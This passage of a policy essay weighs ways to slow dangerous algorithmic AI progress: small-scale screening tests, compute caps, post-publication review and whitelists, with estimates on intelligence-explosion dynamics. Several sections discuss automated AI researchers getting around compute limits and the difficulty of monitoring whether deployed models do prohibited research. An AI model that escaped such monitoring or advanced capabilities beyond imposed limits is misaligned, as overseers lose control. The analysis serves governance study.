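| 50% | 1% | 15 | 34% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 108 | 8% | 1 |
| 90% | 30% | 306 | 3% | 1 |

In the original example, about 19 of every 20 flagged papers are harmless, so a ban on everything flagged would mostly block harmless research. Passing the test lowers a paper's chance of being important only from 1% to 0.56% (5 out of 896).

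In practice, errors would be more common for some methods than for others. A test on small models would have flagged the transformer but missed multi-token prediction, which lowers small models' coding scores. Officials could remove false alarms by retesting the 104 flagged papers on larger models, but they would have to retest the other 896 to find the five that were missed. Those larger tests would themselves be research into making AI more capable.

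Mistaken clearances are also hard to reverse, because once researchers publish a method, anyone with enough compute can scale it up. DeepSeek scaled up multi-token prediction in the same year that Gloeckle and colleagues published it.

### Would a limit on compute be enough?

If a method helps only in large runs, people without much compute will struggle to discover it and gain little from using it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore argue that limits on compute, whether from regulation, energy or chip supply, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Forethought concludes that a hard compute cap makes a ban on research less necessary than people had thought.

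It also concludes that slowing algorithmic research is less effective if compute keeps growing, as in Plan A. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten the LSTM so clearly at current compute budgets that researchers could hardly have missed it.

Forethought's figures give a rough idea of how long a cap would last. Using an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that training efficiency doubles about every 7 months when budgets grow, but about every 13 months when compute is fixed at 10^18 FLOPs. At the slower rate, the compute needed to train a 10^24-FLOP model would fall to 10^22 FLOPs in about seven years instead of four.

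Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers. After that switch, newer recipes and data together achieved about a 15-fold reduction in six years, and at that pace the same hundredfold reduction would take about ten years. These estimates come from much smaller runs than the cap would allow, but they suggest the cap would weaken more slowly than Scher and colleagues assumed.

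The best evidence that a cap would not be enough comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute and hardware used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would still have been possible under a cap set at the compute it took to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s.

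Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute to test. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some did need a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for dividing the memory needed for training among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

The MIRI draft's compute and chip limits would not have stopped the work in the original transformer paper. Training all the paper's models took about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, 1/250 of the level at which the draft requires approval. One machine with eight older chips was enough, and those chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

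Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method works at scale. They also cover only methods that developers of open models adopted. But researchers under a cap would probably use compute more carefully, so more than half of the innovations might have been possible. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median requirement will reach 10^24 FLOPs in 2028.

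*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest essay by Henry Josephson for Epoch AI, reaches a different conclusion from Barnett's. Through a literature review and some small experiments, Josephson and his colleagues found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The two findings are partly compatible, because Barnett counted the compute used to introduce a method, while Josephson also considered what it took to show its value.

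Even showing a method's value can take much less than 10^24 FLOPs. Multi-token prediction began to help in Gloeckle's 1.3-billion-parameter model, which took roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOPs to train by the standard estimate. GPT-3, which was large enough to show the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, took about 3 × 10^23. A cap at 10^24 would have allowed both discoveries.

The cap would have more effect on how much developers could gain from a method. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the cube root of compute, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the advantage at 10^24 FLOPs would be about one-eighth as large as at Grok 4's training compute.

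### Could automated researchers get around the limit?

A compute cap might fail if AI systems could do AI research themselves. In a *software intelligence explosion*, better AI would find better algorithms and data, which would produce still better AI, without more computing hardware. Anson Ho discusses this possibility in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). In the usual model, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies training efficiency by 2^r, where r measures the returns to research. The feedback loop accelerates if r is above 1 and dies out if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

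Ho points out that these estimates credit research effort with gains that may have come from larger training runs, which makes r look too high. However, they assume that efficiency improves threefold a year. Ho's own guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and a faster rate would raise r. He now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still possible.

Automated researchers would also need compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the main question as whether research labour and compute are complements, so that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Economists often represent this with a formula. If L is research labour and K is compute, both set to 1 today and given equal weight, then

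pace of progress = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, K and L are complements. If L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term with L shrinks to zero and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 32 times today's pace, close to the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. The maximum is only 4 times today's pace with ρ = −0.5 and about 1,000 times with ρ = −0.1, so the strength of the bottleneck depends heavily on ρ, which is hard to measure.

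One objection to this argument is that the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which suggests a ρ closer to zero. Forethought argues that compute might become a bottleneck only late in an intelligence explosion. Ho adds that automated researchers might make progress through better data or training tasks, which may depend less on scale. They might also find methods that scale unusually well, though Ho suspects these are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already.

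These objections matter for the MIRI draft because the draft would let existing models keep running on monitored chips. Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to detect whether a model is doing dangerous research than whether someone is training a new one. They wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

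### Alternatives to a small test

Officials could require results from several model sizes and flag methods whose advantage grows with size. This would catch the transformer and mixtures of experts, and it could catch multi-token prediction if the tests went beyond a billion parameters. But even a careful small study cannot rule out that a method will overtake its baseline at a larger size. The trend also depends on tuning both the method and its baseline well, and someone who wanted a method cleared could tune it badly on purpose. Officials would need their own laboratory to check, and its results would amount to a list of the most promising methods.

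Barnett considers limiting researchers' hardware or total compute, for example to 10^21 FLOPs a month. Inspectors could enforce such a rule without predicting what a method will do. But that monthly allowance would be enough to run all the experiments in the original transformer paper 25 times. A much lower limit would also stop harmless research.

**Review after publication.** Plan A would require companies to publish new algorithms, and the participating countries would then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Outside experts could examine a method, so officials would not have to rely on the company that invented it, but anyone else could read about it too. *AI 2040 transparency plan* very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement. The estimate falls to 47% if researchers worked inside secure sites and could publish only approved reports,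 and to 14% if they could not leave or communicate with the outside.

A country that broke the deal could immediately use the banned algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the country would also have far more compute, about 100 times as much by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, the explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. Plan A would steer companies towards methods that work only at large scale because these would be less useful to a small secret project.

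Officials could restrict whole categories of research, such as training methods for general-purpose models, without measuring each paper's effect. This would restrict a great deal of harmless work and could still miss important methods that come from applied research, as the transformer came from work on machine translation. The MIRI draft exempts applied research only if it does not advance general abilities, so officials would again have to predict a method's effect.

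The draft also has a stricter rule for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOPs. Inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. This would keep new methods out of those runs even if nobody had recognised their value. The rule would not cover runs below 10^22 FLOPs, the scale at which researchers developed the transformer. Detecting prohibited research there would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.
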